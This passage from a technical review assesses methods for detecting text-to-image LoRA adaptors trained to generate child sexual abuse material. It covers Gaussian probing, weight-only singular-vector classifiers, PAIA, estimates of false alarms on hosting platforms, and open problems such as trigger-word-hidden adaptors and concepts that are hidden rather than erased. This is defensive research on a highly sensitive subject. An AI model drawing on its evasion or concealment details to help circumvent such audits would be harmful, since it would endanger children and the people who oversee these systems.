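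A second experiment gives stronger evidence against using raw weights. On about 1,000 SDXL adaptors from CivitAI, raw weights and Gaussian probing at first did about equally well. (The paper gives the total as 1,118, but its two groups of 493 and 525 add up to 1,018.) However, the adult adaptors tended to be larger, with a median rank of 64 against 32, and a classifier that saw only the size of each layer's update did about as well as the one using raw weights. The researchers then rescaled every layer's update to the same size and tested the classifiers again without retraining. The probability of ranking an adult adaptor above an ordinary one fell from 0.920 to 0.832 for raw weights and rose from 0.924 to 0.943 for Gaussian probing.

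This rescaling probably changes what the adaptor does, because an update's size determines how strongly it acts. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the rescaling as preserving the adaptor's function, but they don't report whether the rescaled adaptors still worked. The experiment still shows that the raw-weights classifier had relied on the size of the updates.

### Results on real adaptors

For the main test, authorized organizations gave the researchers access to adaptors specialized for child sexual abuse material, but not to any of the underlying images. The ordinary and adult adaptors came from CivitAI. The upper limits in the table are 95 percent confidence limits calculated from the sample sizes.

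| Base model | Probes | Abuse adaptors tested | Missed | Miss rate could be as high as | Ordinary adaptors falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 | 18 | 0 | 15% | under 1% |
| SDXL | 512 | 34 | 0 | 8% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4 | 74 | 0 | 4% | 4.21% |

The classifier also flagged roughly 2 to 4 percent of the adult adaptors as abuse adaptors, including 1.90 percent for FLUX.1-dev. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that some of these may have been trained on abuse material, in which case they aren't errors. A classifier using raw weights did much worse at separating abuse adaptors from the others, with ranking scores of 0.68 to 0.87. The researchers attribute this to the small number of abuse adaptors and the large number of values it has to use.

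The classifier found all 126 abuse adaptors, which is a strong result, but those adaptors came from one set of places and all the others came from CivitAI. People who trade abuse adaptors may share training tools, habits or base checkpoints, and the classifier could have learned to recognize those instead of the content. The controlled study suggests that Gaussian probing is less prone to this than raw weights, but it compared ordinary and adult pictures. A direct test would be to leave all abuse adaptors from one source out of training and then test the classifier on them. The researchers withhold nearly all details about the adaptors' origin, for good reason, so outsiders can't judge how varied the sample was.

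### Reading the weights alone

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, propose a test that never runs the generator, which avoids the question about undecoded latents. An adaptor changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$. Suppose it has learned a single thing. Its update then has the form

$$\Delta W=\gamma\,wa^T,\qquad \Delta Wx=\gamma\,(a^Tx)\,w.$$

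The vector $a$ determines which inputs $x$ trigger the change, $w$ is the direction the adaptor adds to the layer's output, and $\gamma$ is the strength. The first left singular vector of $\Delta W$, called $u_1$, equals $w$ up to length and sign. Because $u_1$ always has length 1, rescaling the update doesn't affect it. Real updates are more complicated, but the researchers still take only $u_1$ from each cross-attention layer, join these vectors and train a simple classifier on the result.

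The researchers used no harmful adaptors. They trained 300 adaptors on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults as a legal substitute for part of the target. All the faces came from one dataset, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognizing the source. The table compares the method with Gaussian probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each score is the probability of ranking an adaptor that belongs to a category above one that doesn't, and 0.5 is chance.

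| Task | Weights only ($u_1$) | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent age of faces | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven kinds of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the two methods raised the last score to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each detects something that the other misses. Gaussian probing's 0.986 is surprising, since Suriyakumar and colleagues found that it could hardly tell ordinary datasets apart. The adaptors may explain the difference, because Africa and colleagues trained each one thoroughly on a single subject, such as one kind of bird. But each of their seven kinds of subject came from its own dataset or datasets, so dataset identity may also have helped both methods.

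The age detector also held up when the researchers tried to hide what an adaptor had learned. They trained 60 adaptors to show a particular age only in response to a trigger word. The detector still scored 0.96 for children and 0.83 on average over the three age groups. (The paper compares the average with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for this measure is 0.5.)

A detector for children would probably also flag harmless adaptors, such as one for a children's book illustrator or for somebody's family photographs. The harmful adaptors combine children with sexual content, and these experiments don't show whether that combination leaves an equally clear trace in the weights. Africa and colleagues say that their results don't guarantee the method would work on real abuse adaptors.

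### When example images are allowed

An older method, prompt-agnostic image-free auditing (PAIA), tests a fine-tuned model for one particular concept, such as a celebrity's face or a copyrighted character, of which the auditor has a few reference pictures. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PAIA, found that the prompt has most of its influence in the early denoising steps. PAIA therefore examines late steps, where the auditor doesn't need to know the word that triggers the concept. It measures how differently the fine-tuned model and its base model behave on inputs related to the concept. A large difference suggests that the fine-tuning taught the concept.

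Yuan and colleagues tested PAIA on 320 models they had fine-tuned themselves and 690 from CivitAI. It was over 90 percent accurate on both sets and 18 to 40 times as fast as the methods they compared it with.

Suriyakumar and colleagues reject PAIA for abuse material because it needs reference pictures that would be illegal to hold. Hosting platforms therefore can't use it, but perhaps hotlines and police agencies that may lawfully hold such pictures could. PAIA could also help when an adult suspects that someone has trained a model to make intimate pictures of them. Mai and colleagues say no established detection method exists for this case. The person could supply ordinary photographs of their face. A match would indicate that the model had learned the face, but not that it produces intimate pictures.

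### False alarms on a large platform

A false-alarm rate of a few percent is a serious problem when nearly all uploads are harmless. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adaptors on a large hosting platform. Of those whose base model they could identify, 68.7 percent were for FLUX models, 18.5 percent for SDXL and 4.0 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Suppose a platform with this mix receives 100,000 adaptors and screens them with Gaussian probing, at the error rates Suriyakumar and colleagues report.

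If all the harmless adaptors were ordinary, the 68,700 for FLUX would produce about $68{,}700\times0.0421\approx2{,}900$ false alarms, and the 22,500 for the two older models would add at most 225. If all the harmless adaptors were adult ones, the total would be about 1,800 to 2,200. The platform can therefore expect roughly 1,800 to 3,100 false alarms. Another 8,800 adaptors are for base models on which nobody has published a test.

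How many flags are correct depends on how common abuse adaptors are, which no source here estimates. The rates below are assumptions, and the calculation also assumes that the reported detection rate of 100 percent is accurate.

| Share of uploads that are abuse adaptors | Found | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 91 | 1,800 to 3,100 | 3 to 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 9 | 1,800 to 3,100 | 0.3 to 0.5% |

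These figures are rough. The FLUX rate comes from only four probes per adaptor, and using more probes might lower it. The survey counts all FLUX variants together, while the test covered only one. But even a much better detector would leave reviewers with mostly harmless files. For half the flags to be correct when one upload in 1,000 is harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1 percent. The published tests are too small to establish such a rate, since even no false alarms in a test of 1,000 harmless adaptors would be compatible with a true rate of 0.3 percent.

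Reviewers also can't settle a doubtful case in the usual way, by generating a few pictures. They have to rely on the file's description, its sample pictures, a second detector that doesn't generate images, or a referral to the police. Descriptions often help little, because Africa and colleagues found detailed training information in only 21 percent of adaptors, and an uploader can falsify that information.

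The legal effect of a flag is also unclear. Under the UK offence, a platform isn't liable for storing a user's file if it didn't know the file was an image generator for abuse material and promptly removes it once it knows. The Act doesn't specify whether a classifier's flag counts as knowledge. If 95 percent of flags are wrong, a single flag is a reason to look more closely, but it is far from proof that the file is such a generator.

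### What a clean result leaves open

These methods detect adaptors specialized for a kind of content. They don't test what the base model can do. If a base model can already produce abuse material, every adaptor for it, including the ones used as harmless examples, starts from that ability. The classifier learns how adaptors differ, so it doesn't detect what they all share.

An adaptor that passes an audit can also become harmful when combined with others. Kale and colleagues trained small diffusion models on pictures of blond people and separate pictures of people wearing glasses, and the models could then generate blond people with glasses. Mai and colleagues describe how investigators may find several tools on a seized device that can produce abuse material only when used together.

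These methods also cannot show that a concept erasure worked. An auditor could compute $\Phi$ for an edited model, since it too differs from its original by a weight change. But training the classifier would require examples of models that had lost a concept and models that had only hidden it, and nobody has such a collection. The methods also use no prompt, and without one, a model edited with UCE or ESD-x should behave much as it did before, whether or not a restoration test could bring the concept back. Kale and colleagues add that existing erasure methods offer only probabilistic guarantees, while preventing abuse material requires strict ones.

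Interpretability could in principle help with some of this, but Kale and colleagues describe its use for auditing this capability as unexplored. They also note that researchers have done little to compare the internal concepts of image generators before and after fine-tuning, especially with LoRA adaptors. One obstacle is that most methods for identifying what a feature represents require looking at generated images. Gaussian probing reads activations, but it doesn't show which concepts led to its verdict.

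Sparse autoencoder features might provide that explanation. An auditor could use lawful pictures to identify features for children and features for adult nudity separately, then check whether an adaptor strengthens both during a run on random noise. A reviewer could weigh this finding more easily than a bare probability. Kale and colleagues also suggest using interpretability to find and weaken the neurons that let a model combine the two concepts. Neither idea has been tested on abuse adaptors, and features shared by several concepts could cause false alarms here too.

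Mai and colleagues want detection methods that work on more than LoRA adaptors and withstand deliberate evasion. They also ask how much evidence of specialization a court would need to infer that someone built a tool for abuse. No prosecutions in either country offer guidance yet. It is also unclear whether results on lawful substitutes, such as the age of synthetic faces, hold for real abuse adaptors. Authorized testers could check this under section 111 once the UK's regulations are in place.
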